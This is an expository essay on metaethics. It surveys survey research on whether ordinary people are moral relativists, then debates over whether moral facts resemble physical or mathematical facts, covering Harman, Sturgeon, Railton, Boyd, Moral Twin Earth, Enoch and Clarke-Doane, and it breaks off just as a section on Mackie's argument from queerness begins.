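Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found in 2011 that people give more relativist answers when the disagreeing parties are culturally far apart. In their best-known scenario, a man tests the sharpness of a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. One judge thinks this is wrong and another thinks it is permissible, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the judges must be mistaken. The average rating was 5.4 when both judges were American. It fell to 4.4 when the second judge belonged to an isolated warrior people in the Amazon, and to 3.2 when the second judge was an alien whose species cares only about making pentagons. Sarkissian and colleagues concluded that people answer as relativists once they seriously consider a very different way of life.

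Sousa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and found a similar decline, from 5.8 to 4.9 to 4.3. They also asked what participants had assumed about the second judge. Many doubted that the alien understood that the victim didn't want to be stabbed, and participants had the same doubt, to a lesser extent, about the Amazonian warrior. If the alien imagines a harmless act or the warrior imagines a ritual, the two judges are evaluating different acts, and both can be right even if relativism is false. These doubts did not explain the whole effect, because participants still gave more relativist answers about the distant judges after Sousa and colleagues controlled for them.

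They then rewrote the story so that the victim was innocent and unwilling, and asked participants to choose between "only the first judge is correct", "both are correct" and "there is no truth of the matter". When both judges were American, 82 per cent said that only the one who condemned the act was correct. With the Amazonian judge, 74 per cent said so, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the alien, 53 per cent did. In a third study, the alien could not feel pain, and 70 per cent gave this answer when it understood that humans find stabbing painful and undesirable, compared with 48 per cent when it did not.

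These answers therefore depend a great deal on participants' understanding, which weakens the case that people are relativists about obvious injustice. It is less certain that the answers express a belief in stance-independent facts. In their last study, Sousa and colleagues described an Amazonian father who kills his healthy child for being unattractive, in a society that accepts this. When an outsider called the act inherently wrong, whatever the prevailing cultural norms, 92 per cent of participants said the outsider was correct. Sousa and colleagues argue that no relativist or subjectivist could agree with that statement. The statement clearly rules out the view that wrongness depends on culture, but it may not rule out the view that wrongness depends on the speaker's own attitude. When the father killed a child who was dying of a contagious disease, agreement fell to 37 per cent, but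 some of those who disagreed may have thought the killing was objectively permissible.

These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Pölzler and Wright. The difference is probably due in part to the examples, since Sousa and colleagues asked about murder and Pölzler and Wright asked about matters such as immigration and the death penalty. Another reason may be that "right" is ambiguous. Some participants in Sousa's studies explained that both judges were correct according to their own values, which may mean only that each judge was being consistent. An objectivist could agree with that. Participants may well have read Pölzler and Wright's question about two people who each share the majority view of their own culture in the same way.

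### Objectivism as a sign of intolerance

People may sometimes hear "there is only one correct answer" as a remark about how the speaker treats opponents. Moss and colleagues suggest that such statements serve largely to signal whether the speaker will tolerate disagreement, with relativist statements signaling that they will and objectivist statements that they won't. They ran five studies to test parts of this idea.

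In one study, 210 people read about "John", who was either an objectivist, who thought moral disagreements have at most one correct answer, or a relativist, who thought each side can be correct by its own standards. They rated the relativist as more tolerant, more empathic, better in character and more desirable as a friend or colleague. In a second study, 200 people rated an objectivist and a relativist side by side. The results were similar, except that people also rated the objectivist as more serious about morality.

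In the third study, which added particular moral issues, 440 participants each rated 16 people who agreed or disagreed with them on an issue and were either objectivist or relativist about it. Participants always thought the relativists were more tolerant. But they thought relativists had better moral character only among people who disagreed with them. Among people who agreed with them, they thought better of the objectivists, perhaps because an ally who says the other side might also be right can seem uncommitted.

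Participants could also use these signals when asked to. In the fourth study, 352 people chose the answer they thought would impress someone who shared their view on an issue, and then the answer they thought would impress someone who rejected it. They chose the relativist answer more often for the opponent. When asked what mattered more for looking good, 67 per cent chose appearing tolerant when facing an opponent, compared with 21 per cent when facing an ally.

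The fifth study tested whether people do this without instructions. Moss and colleagues told some of 1,094 participants that a future participant who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate their answers. Levels of relativism did not detectably differ between participants who expected an opponent, those who expected an ally, and a control group who expected no evaluation. Moss and colleagues suspect that the opinion of an anonymous stranger online mattered too little to affect anyone, but accept that reputation may influence these judgements less than they proposed. So there is good evidence that listeners associate objectivism with intolerance, but little evidence so far that people become objectivists or relativists to make a good impression.

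The association makes surveys harder to interpret, because a person who wants to seem open-minded about abortion may say that both sides can be right without meaning that the facts vary with the believer. The participants also differed from the general public. All five studies recruited Americans online, and the first three used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where about 40 per cent of workers are atheist or agnostic, compared with about 10 per cent of Americans. Moss and colleagues expect that a close-knit community with strict moral standards might think better of objectivists.

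### What popular opinion could show

Enoch thinks that, given how moral thought appears from the inside, objectivism should be "the view to beat". This is a presumptive argument, which holds that because morality seems objective to people, we should believe that it is until someone gives us a good reason not to. Pölzler and Wright reply that if such an argument works at all, their results favour anti-realism. The American philosopher David Brink, who defends a presumption for realism, had already written that he was not predicting the result of a Gallup poll. He meant that realism is implicit in how people argue and deliberate, whatever they say about metaethics. A survey that teaches people philosophical distinctions and then asks for their theory could miss this implicit commitment. But Pölzler and Wright note that realists have offered little evidence for it beyond a few contested thought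 experiments. They add that early attempts to measure it, including one by Lieuwe Zijlstra, suggest that most people may be anti-realists implicitly as well.

Even if everyone turned out to be an objectivist, that would do little to show that objectivism is true. Hopster compares this to the fact that many people once believed in witches, which did little to make the existence of witches more probable. Intuitions deserve weight when people have some way of getting the matter right, so physicists are right to ignore the public's intuitions about how particles behave. Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether people can detect stance-independent moral facts, so a realist cannot assume that they can in order to give the intuitions weight.

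How much people's views count as evidence depends partly on what causes them. Pölzler and Wright's review describes experiments in which a stronger desire to punish a wrongdoer made people more objectivist about the wrong. That desire would have the same effect if there were no objective moral facts, so a belief that rests on it is poorly supported. People also become more objectivist about an issue when they learn that most others agree about it, and agreement can be a reasonable, if fallible, sign that there is something to be right about. The argument from punishment also does little to undermine objectivist philosophers who hold their views for other reasons.

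Surveys are more relevant to what moral words mean. Mackie's error theory depends on the premise that ordinary moral claims are meant to describe objective values. If many people use "wrong" without meaning to describe anything objective, their claims may be true, though not in the way a realist hopes. Hopster thinks the existing evidence counts somewhat against Mackie, but nobody had tested his premise directly when Hopster wrote. Some philosophers would also deny that speakers' opinions settle what their words mean. People used "water" to refer to H2O for centuries while holding false theories about it, and "wrong" might refer to a property that most speakers misdescribe.

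Moral claims may also differ in kind. Most philosophers have assumed that "murder is wrong" and "smoking in public places is wrong" are the same kind of claim. But if the variation in the surveys reflects what people mean, some moral sentences may be meant to state objective facts while others express a personal or local standard. Enoch's tests use slavery, racism and sex discrimination, and his readers mostly agree about these. Trying the spinach joke on a more disputed issue, such as assisted death, would help show how far his results extend.

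Even if relativism is correct about morality, a majority vote would not settle metaethics. A relativist may hold that a society's approval of slavery makes "slavery is permissible" true relative to that society, without holding that the society's belief in moral realism would make moral realism true.

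## Comparing moral facts with physical facts

If slavery was wrong even where everyone approved of it, then its wrongness, like gravity, did not depend on what people believed. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains tides, orbits and falling stones, so one way to test the comparison is to ask whether wrongness explains anything.

### Harman's challenge

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman compared ethics with science in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). Its opening chapter, *Ethics and observation*, begins with a similarity. People test moral principles against cases and give some of them up, much as physicists do with theories. Take the principle that if either five people or one person can live, you should save the five. If a doctor can save either the worst injured of six accident victims or the other five, saving the five seems right, which supports the principle. But suppose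 that five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man who has come in for tests could supply them all. The principle implies that the doctor should cut him up, and hardly anyone accepts that.

Harman also allows that people can see that something is wrong. If you turn a corner and find children pouring petrol on a cat and setting it alight, you can see that this is wrong without working anything out. You can see it only because you already hold moral views, but scientific observation depends on prior beliefs too. A physicist who looks into a cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails, needs a good deal of theory to think "There goes a proton."

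Harman compares a physicist who sees a trail and thinks a proton caused it with someone who sees children burning a cat and thinks "That's wrong". He asks what best explains each thought. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail. If her training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. To explain the moral thought, we need the children, the burning cat and the observer's moral outlook. We don't seem to need to assume that the act really was wrong, because anyone with that outlook would have had the same thought. Harman concludes that the reaction is evidence about the observer and not about moral facts. Even if the children burned the cat *because* it was wrong, he thinks their belief that it was wrong explains what they did.

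Harman's challenge assumes that an observation is evidence only for things that help to explain it, which is too simple. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, though the coming storm does not explain the fall. But we trust barometers because we know how air pressure is connected with storms, and Harman can ask for a similar account of how moral facts are connected with moral judgements.

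Harman describes one way there could be moral facts. Facts about the average American never explain what any particular American does, but they are still facts because they are made up of facts about individuals. Similarly, scientists may be able to explain why a lemon looks yellow by describing its surface, the light and the viewer's eyes, but this would not show that lemons have no colour. Wrongness might likewise be made up of ordinary facts that do explain things. Cline (2015) writes in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* that Harman accepted a view of this sort, called reductive naturalism, on which moral properties are identical to properties we can describe in other terms.

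It is hard to say which properties these are. A good watch keeps accurate time and a good heart pumps blood steadily, and whether they do so is a matter of fact. In these cases, "good" means roughly "serves the relevant interests". But the interests of the man in Room 306 conflict with those of the five patients, so this definition does not tell the doctor what to do.

### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon, a philosopher at Cornell University, replied that moral facts often explain things. For example, he argued that Hitler ordered the murder of millions because he was morally depraved. Sturgeon also cited a historian's verdict on Selim Woodworth, a naval officer who was supposed to help rescue the Donner Party, pioneers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. Woodworth saw to his own comforts instead of organising the search because, the historian wrote, he was "no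 damn good".

MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) describes the test Sturgeon used to judge whether an assumption is relevant to explaining an event. If the assumption is irrelevant, the event would have happened even if the assumption had been false. To test whether Hitler's depravity helps explain his orders, we ask whether he would have given them had he not been depraved.

Moral facts supervene on ordinary ones, which means that two people cannot differ in moral character unless they also differ in something else, such as what they want or how they treat others. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would have lacked his racism, paranoia and self-importance, and he would not have ordered the killings. If slavery had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly. Suppose you see children set a cat on fire and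 think "That's wrong." If they had not been acting wrongly, perhaps because they were pouring water on the cat to clean it, you would not have thought so. Sturgeon treats this as a claim about particular judges, which could be false. Someone who hates children, and assumes they are misbehaving whenever they have fun, would condemn them whatever they did, so the wrongness of the act would not explain her judgement.

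Harman can answer that Sturgeon should have imagined a case in which every ordinary fact stays the same, including Hitler's hatreds, his orders and the burning cat, and only the depravity and the wrongness are missing. We would still have condemned Hitler and the children, so the moral facts seem to make no difference to our judgments.

Sturgeon grants this but argues that protons fail the same test. We ordinarily believe that anyone who orders the murder of millions must be depraved, so in Harman's version we have to imagine that our moral beliefs are wildly mistaken. If the physicist's theory were wildly mistaken, and vapour trails were not a sign of protons, she would still have looked at the trail and thought "There goes a proton." Both kinds of fact therefore pass the test if we may rely on our background beliefs and fail it if we may not.

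This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the test singles out morality. It does not show that wrongness itself explains anything, because Sturgeon's "had he not been" claims can be true for another reason. For example, if ice-cream sales had been lower one July, fewer people would have drowned, but only because the weather would have been colder. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture uses the example of Charles, who believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard. Her keeping her word already explains his belief, which seems to leave nothing for her goodness to explain. Her goodness would then be epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies a cause but has no effects of its own.

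This argument would also imply that beliefs and genes explain nothing, since neurons can account for whatever a belief makes someone do, and atoms for whatever a gene does. Few people accept that conclusion. Sturgeon and other Cornell realists think moral properties explain things too. In their view, moral properties consist of natural facts but cannot be reduced to them, because one moral property can take many forms. For example, we learn something from "Racial oppression caused unrest in apartheid South Africa" that we would not learn from a list of laws and arrests, since a different set of oppressive laws would probably have caused unrest too.

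Cline grants that oppression causes unrest but doubts that this helps the Cornell realists. Words like "oppressive", "honest" and "kind" seem both to describe and to evaluate, and philosophers call the concepts they express thick. "Good" and "wrong" express thin concepts, which evaluate without describing much. Cline relies on the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen's theory that even thick words do not evaluate as part of their meaning. Someone who asks "Is that show lewd?" suggests that lewd things are bad, and so does someone who answers that it isn't. What a sentence implies by its meaning normally disappears when the sentence is denied or turned into a question, so this suggestion probably comes from attitudes the speakers share.

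If Väyrynen's theory is right, "oppression causes unrest" explains unrest by a descriptive property and does not show whether wrongness causes anything. Cornell realists would then have to accept reductive naturalism or rely on their least convincing examples, such as the claim that Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize. The theory is controversial, and Cline assumes it without a full defence. It is not a problem for a reductive naturalist who can say what goodness and wrongness are.

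### Railton on what is good and what is right

In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) sets two conditions for any fact that a realist believes in. The fact must have its features whether or not we think it does, and we must be able to interact with it in ways that shape what we think and do. He first applies these conditions to what is good for a single person.

In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He craves milk, but he is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with perfect reasoning and complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. What he wants for himself now may be different, since someone who knows everything has no use for more information, for example. On Railton's account, what is good for a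 person is whatever a fully informed version of that person would want them to want.

Fluids are good for Lonnie because of the state of his body, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them. The state of his body also explains what Lonnie-Plus would want. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist would give the right probability that a uranium sample will decay at a certain rate, but the laws of physics make that probability right.

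In an example of Railton's, a traveler named Lonnie is ill abroad and comes to want what is good for him without understanding why. He sees a sign for 7-Up, buys some because it is familiar, and feels better the next day. After a few more trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he gets sick on a trip. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. It is unreliable, and people can live their whole lives without noticing some of their deepest interests. But when it works, what is good for people helps explain what they come to want.

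Railton thinks morality applies when the interests of more than one person are at stake. On his view, an act or social arrangement is right to the extent that it is rational from a social point of view, which considers all the facts and counts the interests of everyone affected equally. Claims about what ought to be the case are then a kind of factual claim. If a roof collapses under snow, a builder may explain that the rafters ought to have been thicker. The "ought" refers to what a roof needs to bear that load, and it helps explain why this one fell.

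In the same way, Railton argues, a society that discounts the interests of some group becomes prone to unrest. Morale falls and authority weakens, and this can happen while everyone, including the group's members, still believes the society is just. Crispin Wright found it hard to think of anything that an obligation explains except through people recognising it. Railton's unjust society is a possible counterexample, because the injustice has effects before anyone recognises it.

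Discontent can also push a society towards treating the group better, so Railton thinks societies can learn about morality, though unevenly. He points to the widening of moral concern from the tribe to the whole species, and to the growing tendency to justify moral rules by their effects on people. He also expects societies to agree early on rules against theft and aggression, which benefit almost everyone, and to be slower to condemn slavery or caste. He does not claim that progress is inevitable. Plantation slavery in the Americas arose late in history and lasted for centuries. Railton calls his historical accounts sketchy and one-sided.

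A weakness in this argument is that only some groups can cause unrest, while the social point of view also includes those who cannot. Railton mentions children and future generations, and suggests that other people come to treat these groups' interests as their own. But if societies mostly make concessions to groups that can force them to, the balance of power may explain moral change better than rightness does. Cases in which a society protected people who could not demand protection would be better evidence for Railton, unless some other motive explained them.

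Railton's account of what is good for one person is also disputed, most recently in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025). Railton admits that complete knowledge might change someone's psychology so much that his new wants would be a poor guide to his old interests.

### Boyd on goodness as a natural kind

Richard Boyd, another Cornell realist, thought that goodness could be a natural property even if nobody could define it. In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), he compared it to a biological species. No single trait makes an animal a tiger, since a tiger can be white or have three legs. But tigers have many traits in common, and interbreeding and shared ancestry keep those traits together. Boyd called a kind like this a homeostatic property cluster, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady.

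On Boyd's view, goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, including health, love, friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. These goods tend to support one another, as when friends help each other through illness, and practices such as mutual respect and democratic government help hold the cluster together. People have to study how human lives go to find out what belongs in it. Adams (2003), in *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence*, notes that Boyd does not define ethical properties in other terms partly because the causal role of each involves its relations to the others.

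The table below applies the earlier questions about objectivity to Railton's account of rightness and Boyd's account of goodness.

| Question | Railton's rightness | Boyd's goodness |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need minds to exist? | Yes, because it depends on people's interests | Yes, because it consists of human goods |
| Does opinion settle it? | No | No |
| Could everyone be wrong? | Yes | Yes about many things, but not about everything indefinitely |
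| Same answer for every judge? | Yes, for a given act in given circumstances | Yes, except perhaps in borderline cases |
| Does it help explain what we observe? | Yes, if injustice causes unrest as he says | Yes, if goodness belongs in the best explanations of human affairs |
| Would competent inquirers converge? | In favourable conditions | Largely, if nothing distorts their judgement |

Boyd cannot say that everyone might be wrong about everything, because on his theory of how words get their meaning, "good" refers to goodness only if people's use of the word tends to become more accurate over time. In borderline cases, biologists sometimes find no definite answer to whether two populations belong to one species, and some moral questions may have no definite answer either.

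Railton describes value as "objective, though relational". It exists only because humans do, but opinion does not settle what it is. If fluids were good for Lonnie because his idealised self, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to want them, value would depend on an attitude and the theory would not be stance-independent. Railton avoids this by saying that the wants of Lonnie-Plus only indicate what is good for Lonnie. However, the underlying facts include Lonnie's existing tastes, so what is good for a person can still depend partly on what that person likes.

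### Moral Twin Earth

Finding a natural property that explains moral behaviour is not enough to show that the property is goodness. Millum (2008), in *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations*, starts from the biological function of morality and identifies a natural kind that could explain what realists use moral facts to explain. But even if the function of morality is cooperation with one's own group, such cooperation may not always be good.

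G. E. Moore's 1903 open question argument generalises this doubt. A person can agree that an act produces happiness and still sensibly ask whether it is good, but nobody can sensibly ask whether a good act is good. Moore thought the same would hold for any natural property, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property. Harman points out that a similar argument would "prove" to someone who knew no chemistry that water is not H2O. The argument shows at most that "good" does not mean the same as any description of natural facts. Many naturalists already accept this, but they need to explain how the word "good" refers to a property that its users cannot define.

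The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had shown how this might work for "water". He imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. The people there call it "water", but most philosophers think that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, because the use of each word is causally connected with a different substance. If a visitor from Earth says "That isn't water" and a local says "Yes, it is", they are not disagreeing, because they are talking about different substances.

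In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this story against Boyd. As Väyrynen explains in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, they imagined a planet where people use "good" much as we do when they deliberate, praise and blame, but apply it to different things. For example, people on Earth might call an act good if it maximises happiness, while people on Moral Twin Earth call it good if they could will everyone to act on the same principle. An Earthling might then say that killing one innocent person to save many is good, and a Twin Earthling might deny it. If "good" works like "water", it refers to a different property on each planet, and the two speakers are talking past each other. But Horgan and Timmons think the two plainly disagree, and conclude that "good" does not work like "water".

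Some defenders of naturalism doubt this reaction. Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Horgan and Timmons describe the case too thinly and that it loses its force when described in more detail. Merli adds that the two speakers could disagree about what to do even if they meant different things by "good", provided that the final "ought" before action expresses an attitude. This preserves the disagreement but makes the last step of moral thinking a matter of attitude, not natural fact. Horgan and Timmons have defended their argument against several critics, replying to David Copp in *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000) and to Jorn Sonderholm in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

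Väyrynen replies that critics have overlooked part of Boyd's theory. For "good" to refer to goodness, goodness must regularly cause people to use the word, and at least some of those people must also be fairly skilled at finding out what is good, so that their beliefs move closer to the truth. Väyrynen then asks what would happen if people on both planets went on reasoning without bias. If their views converged, they were probably talking about the same property all along, as Horgan and Timmons want. If their views never converged, people on at most one planet were getting closer to the truth about goodness. The planets must then differ in the role "good" plays, in how accurate people's beliefs were to begin with, or in how reliable their methods are. Väyrynen thinks any such difference makes it unclear whether they mean the same thing by "good", and Horgan and Timmons's argument works only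 if they clearly do.

This weakens the thought experiment as an objection to Boyd, but it leaves open what makes one planet's property, rather than the other's, goodness. Each planet might get steadily better at identifying its own property and conclude that the other was mistaken. A realist needs something other than local usage to settle which is right. Väyrynen does not claim to have settled whether Boyd's condition on reference is correct.

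### Authority over what we do

People who call an act wrong usually mean that there is a reason not to do it, even for someone who wants to. Nothing in physics has this kind of authority. As an essay in Boston Review puts it, "A dropped stone is under no obligation to fall, it just does." Mackie thought a fact that gave everyone a reason to act, whatever they wanted, would be so unlike anything else in the world that we should not believe such facts exist.

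Railton accepts that moral facts do not give everyone a reason to act. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described a "sensible knave" who cheats whenever it benefits him. Railton's version, called Knave, agrees that cheating is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" He understands justice and carefully distinguishes people who are just from those who only seem so, because this helps him plan. If reasons for action come from a person's ends, as Railton thinks, Knave may have no reason to be just.

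Railton argues that morality still applies to Knave. In his view, it can be true that someone ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve none of her ends, because what is right depends on the interests of everyone affected. He compares this to logic. Someone who has mixed up two half-forgotten acquaintances may have contradictory beliefs about them. She has little reason to look for the mistake, but her beliefs are still inconsistent.

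A critic can reply that etiquette also applies to people who don't care about it, and that the wrongness of cruelty has a stronger hold on us than the rule about which fork to use. Railton's partial answer is that people care a great deal about whether they can justify their conduct from a point of view other than their own. This gives most people, though not Knave, a reason to care about morality. Railton also doubts that morality would seem more important to us if someone proved that it served even the most repugnant person's ends.

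A realist who thinks that Knave has a reason to be just will say that Railton has misdescribed her view. She claims that Knave has this reason whatever his ends are, not that justice would serve them. Railton can reply that he has no clear idea of what such a reason would be, so the dispute is about whether all reasons depend on what a person wants. Reasons that involve gravity seem to depend on this. Gravity will pull a climber down whatever she wants, but it gives her a reason to check her rope only because she wants to avoid a fall, or wants something else that a fall would prevent.

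## Comparing moral facts with mathematical facts, and the view that there are none

Railton keeps moral facts within the reach of science by accepting that some people may have no reason to act on them. Many realists think the most important thing about morality is that it gives everyone reasons to act, so they drop the comparison with gravity. They hold that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and that everyone has a reason to avoid it whatever they want, but that its wrongness has no effects. They usually compare moral facts to mathematical ones. Seven was prime before anyone could count, and its being prime doesn't cause anything.

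*Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (Justin Clarke-Doane, 2024) quotes an early version of the comparison from G. E. Moore. A man adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34 because he first added 5 and 7 and got 25. Nobody concludes from his mistake that sums are a matter of opinion. Moore thought moral mistakes were similar, except that ethics is so intricate that it is much harder to convince someone he has made one.

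Realists of this sort are non-naturalists. McPherson and Plunkett describe David Enoch's version, which he calls robust realism. On this view, ethical facts are irreducibly normative, meaning that they concern what there is reason to do and cannot be restated in other terms. They also rest on nothing more basic and do not depend on anyone's psychology. Other non-naturalists, such as Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, accept irreducibly normative truths but deny that these add anything to the contents of the world.

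A non-naturalist can agree with Harman that we never need moral facts to explain an observation, but she then needs some other reason to believe in them.

### Enoch's argument from deliberation

Harman made an exception for mathematics. Nobody observes numbers, but physicists cannot easily state the law of gravity, or use it to explain an orbit, without them. The American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that anyone who accepts our best physics should also accept the mathematics in it. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch claims that a similar argument supports truths about reasons. He sees the two arguments as applications of one principle, and Worsnip sets out the steps in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*.

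| Step | Mathematics | Reasons for action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The principle | We are justified in believing in whatever is indispensable to a project that we cannot rationally give up | The same |
| 2. The project | Explaining what we observe | Deliberating about what to do |
| 3. What the project needs | Numbers and other mathematical objects | Irreducibly normative truths |
| 4. The conclusion | We are justified in believing that numbers exist | We are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths |

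Enoch calls something indispensable to a project if removing it would undermine, or at least greatly weaken, our reason for engaging in the project. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to report a friend's mistake. She is trying to get the answer right and worries about overlooking something, unlike a shopper picking one of two identical tins of soup. If she became convinced that no answer was better than any other, she might as well toss a coin. Enoch concludes that deliberating commits her to truths about what she has reason to do, and that her choice does not create these truths.

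An anti-realist can accept most of this. Perhaps the nurse is trying to discover what she would want after careful reflection. She could then get the answer wrong, even though it depends on her own attitudes. Enoch can reply that she is asking something else, since she might worry that her reflective self would be callous. The anti-realist may say that this worry only expresses another of her values. Step 3 is therefore much easier to defend for truths about reasons in general than for stance-independent truths.

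Another objection to Step 1 is that needing to believe something does not make it true. A shipwrecked sailor may need to believe in rescue in order to keep swimming, but that need is not evidence that a ship is coming. Enoch answers that the same problem arises for inferring the best explanation. Scientists infer that the best explanation of their data is probably true, yet nothing guarantees that the universe fits our ideas of a good explanation. He argues that we are justified in using this method because we cannot rationally stop trying to understand the world, and without the method we would have no chance of succeeding.

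Worsnip accepts that answer for the sake of argument but objects to a different step. Explaining things consists partly in inferring the best explanation, so our need to explain justifies that method, which in turn justifies belief in electrons. Enoch's conclusion requires inferring that whatever deliberation presupposes must exist. The nurse deliberates by thinking about her friend and the patients, without making that inference, and may never think about metaethics at all. So even if deliberation presupposes normative truths, our need to deliberate does not justify Enoch's method of inferring that they exist.

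McPherson and Plunkett object to an earlier step in the argument, denying that our need for a method gives us the right kind of justification for trusting it. In *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Kelley tries to repair the argument by starting from inquiry instead of action. She argues that belief in robust normative facts is justified because creatures like us cannot inquire successfully without it. This justification is less like the sailor's, since the aim is now to find out what is true.

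### Knowledge without observation

Even a philosopher who rejects Enoch's argument may find the mathematical comparison useful for explaining how anyone could know moral truths. We need experience to learn that David hit his friend, but concluding from this that he did wrong seems to take only thought, as does working out from the definition of a prime number that 7 is prime.

One objection to comparing morality with mathematics is that mathematicians have proofs. Clarke-Doane (2014) replies in *Moral Epistemology* that a proof shows only that a theorem follows from certain axioms, and that anyone can choose moral axioms and deduce consequences from them. Proof would set mathematics apart if its axioms were self-evident, but many are not. For example, the axiom of replacement in set theory is roughly that if you swap each member of a set for some other object according to a rule, the results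 also form a set. It implies that extremely large infinities exist, and its main attraction is that it lets mathematicians prove other things they already find plausible. Moral philosophers work in much the same way when they use reflective equilibrium, testing a principle against cases and revising whichever seems less secure.

Mathematicians also disagree more than outsiders suppose. Hermann Weyl rejected a principle on which standard calculus rests, and Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor. These views are rare, but Clarke-Doane thinks we should measure the proportion of disagreement only among people who have a view. Most mathematicians study what follows from the axioms and hold no serious opinion about whether the axioms are true. Only philosophers who deny that there are any mathematical truths dispute that 1 + 1 = 2, and likewise only philosophers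 who deny that there are any moral truths dispute that burning babies for fun is wrong.

The comparison with mathematics strengthens the case for objective morality only if we remain as confident in mathematics as before. A reader who learns that set theorists cannot prove their axioms may become less confident about infinite sets without becoming more confident about ethics.

Clarke-Doane concedes that science supports some mathematics in a way that it supports no moral claim, but he adds that this support does not extend to higher set theory, which physicists never use and Quine was willing to abandon. Even the mathematics that physicists do use may be replaceable. The American philosopher Hartry Field tried to show this by restating Newton's theory of gravity without numbers, reasoning that numbers play no part in keeping the moon in orbit.

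In a 2025 symposium in the journal *Analysis*, the British philosopher Paul Horwich argued that ordinary mathematical beliefs are easier to justify than ethical ones because they help to explain natural phenomena, at least when we interpret them as being about physical things such as spacetime. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, answers that modern physics leaves no clear line between physical and mathematical things. Quantum physicists, for example, describe the state of a system by a vector in an abstract space, and it is hard to say what physical object that vector is. This is a problem for anyone who accepts only the mathematics of physical things, but it does not give moral claims a scientific use. Gill, in *Morality is not like mathematics*, finds no important similarity between the two subjects, either in what they are about or in how we know them, and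 rejects Clarke-Doane's arguments, among others.

Clarke-Doane thinks moral facts are in one respect easier to know about than mathematical facts. It is hard to see how a human brain could form accurate beliefs about the number 2, which has no location and no effects. "Osama bin Laden was wicked" is about a man, and people could observe what he did. Wickedness itself may cause nothing, but being a restaurant may also cause nothing beyond the cooking, serving and paying that go on there, and nobody thinks our beliefs about restaurants are a mystery. A critic will say that anyone who knows about the cooking, serving and paying already knows that the place is a restaurant, whereas two people can know every ordinary fact about an abortion and still disagree about whether it was wrong. Clarke-Doane replies that some philosophers believe only in elementary particles and so intelligibly deny that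 there are restaurants. But these philosophers doubt that any everyday objects exist, which seems different from accepting every ordinary fact about an act and being unable to tell whether it was wrong.

The comparison with mathematics breaks down over how many right answers a question can have. For centuries, mathematicians tried to settle whether Euclid's parallel postulate was true. It says, in effect, that exactly one line parallel to a given line passes through any point not on it. Mathematicians now study geometries in which the postulate holds and others in which it fails, and both kinds are legitimate as pure mathematics. Clarke-Doane thinks the same is true of most disputed axioms outside arithmetic, because there are mathematical structures to fit each side. But learning that killing the man in Room 306 is right in one moral system and wrong in another doesn't help the doctor with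 five dying patients, who must still either kill him or not. Clarke-Doane infers that practical questions are objective in a way that mathematical ones are not, since they need a single answer, though he does not think that moral facts supply it.

### Why moral differences need other differences

Suppose two nurses each give a dying patient the same dose of a painkiller, with the same motives, consent and results. It would be baffling to hear that one acted wrongly and the other did not, if nothing else differed. The principle that moral facts cannot differ unless ordinary facts do is called supervenience. Sturgeon used it in his reply to Harman, and Clarke-Doane calls it "a virtual datum". Nearly everyone in metaethics accepts it.

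Naturalists can easily explain why two acts that are alike in every other way cannot differ in wrongness. If the wrongness of an act consists in the misery it causes, two acts that cause the same misery must be equally wrong, just as two glasses with the same molecules in them cannot differ in whether they contain water. For non-naturalists, wrongness is a further fact, distinct from facts such as the act's motives and the misery it causes. Distinct facts can usually vary independently, as when two cars of the same weight differ in colour, so non-naturalists have to explain why wrongness can never vary by itself.

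Comparing morality with mathematics offers only limited help, because mathematical facts do not vary. Seven is prime whatever happens, but whether an act is wrong depends on what happened. Non-naturalists usually respond by separating basic moral principles from their application. On this view, the principle that it is wrong to cause pain for amusement holds in every possible situation, as a theorem does, and ordinary facts determine which acts it condemns. A national law is similarly general, so two drivers in the same country who do the same thing in the same circumstances either both break it or both obey it. Moral principles would work the same way but apply everywhere.

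Supervenience follows if such principles exist, but this raises the question of why they hold in every possible situation. A legislature can make a law general, but nobody legislated morality. The meanings of the words don't seem to guarantee the principles either, because someone can think it harmless to break a promise that everyone has forgotten without misunderstanding "promise" or "wrong". A non-naturalist can answer that explanations have to end somewhere and that this is a reasonable place. Opponents count the unexplained necessity against the theory, and naturalists avoid this problem.

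### Mackie's argument from queerness

J. L. Mackie asked a related question in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). When we say that an act is wrong because it is deliberately cruel, he asked, what does this "because" refer to in the world? The question is part of his argument from queerness (that is, strangeness), which he came to regard as stronger than his other main argument, from moral disagreement.

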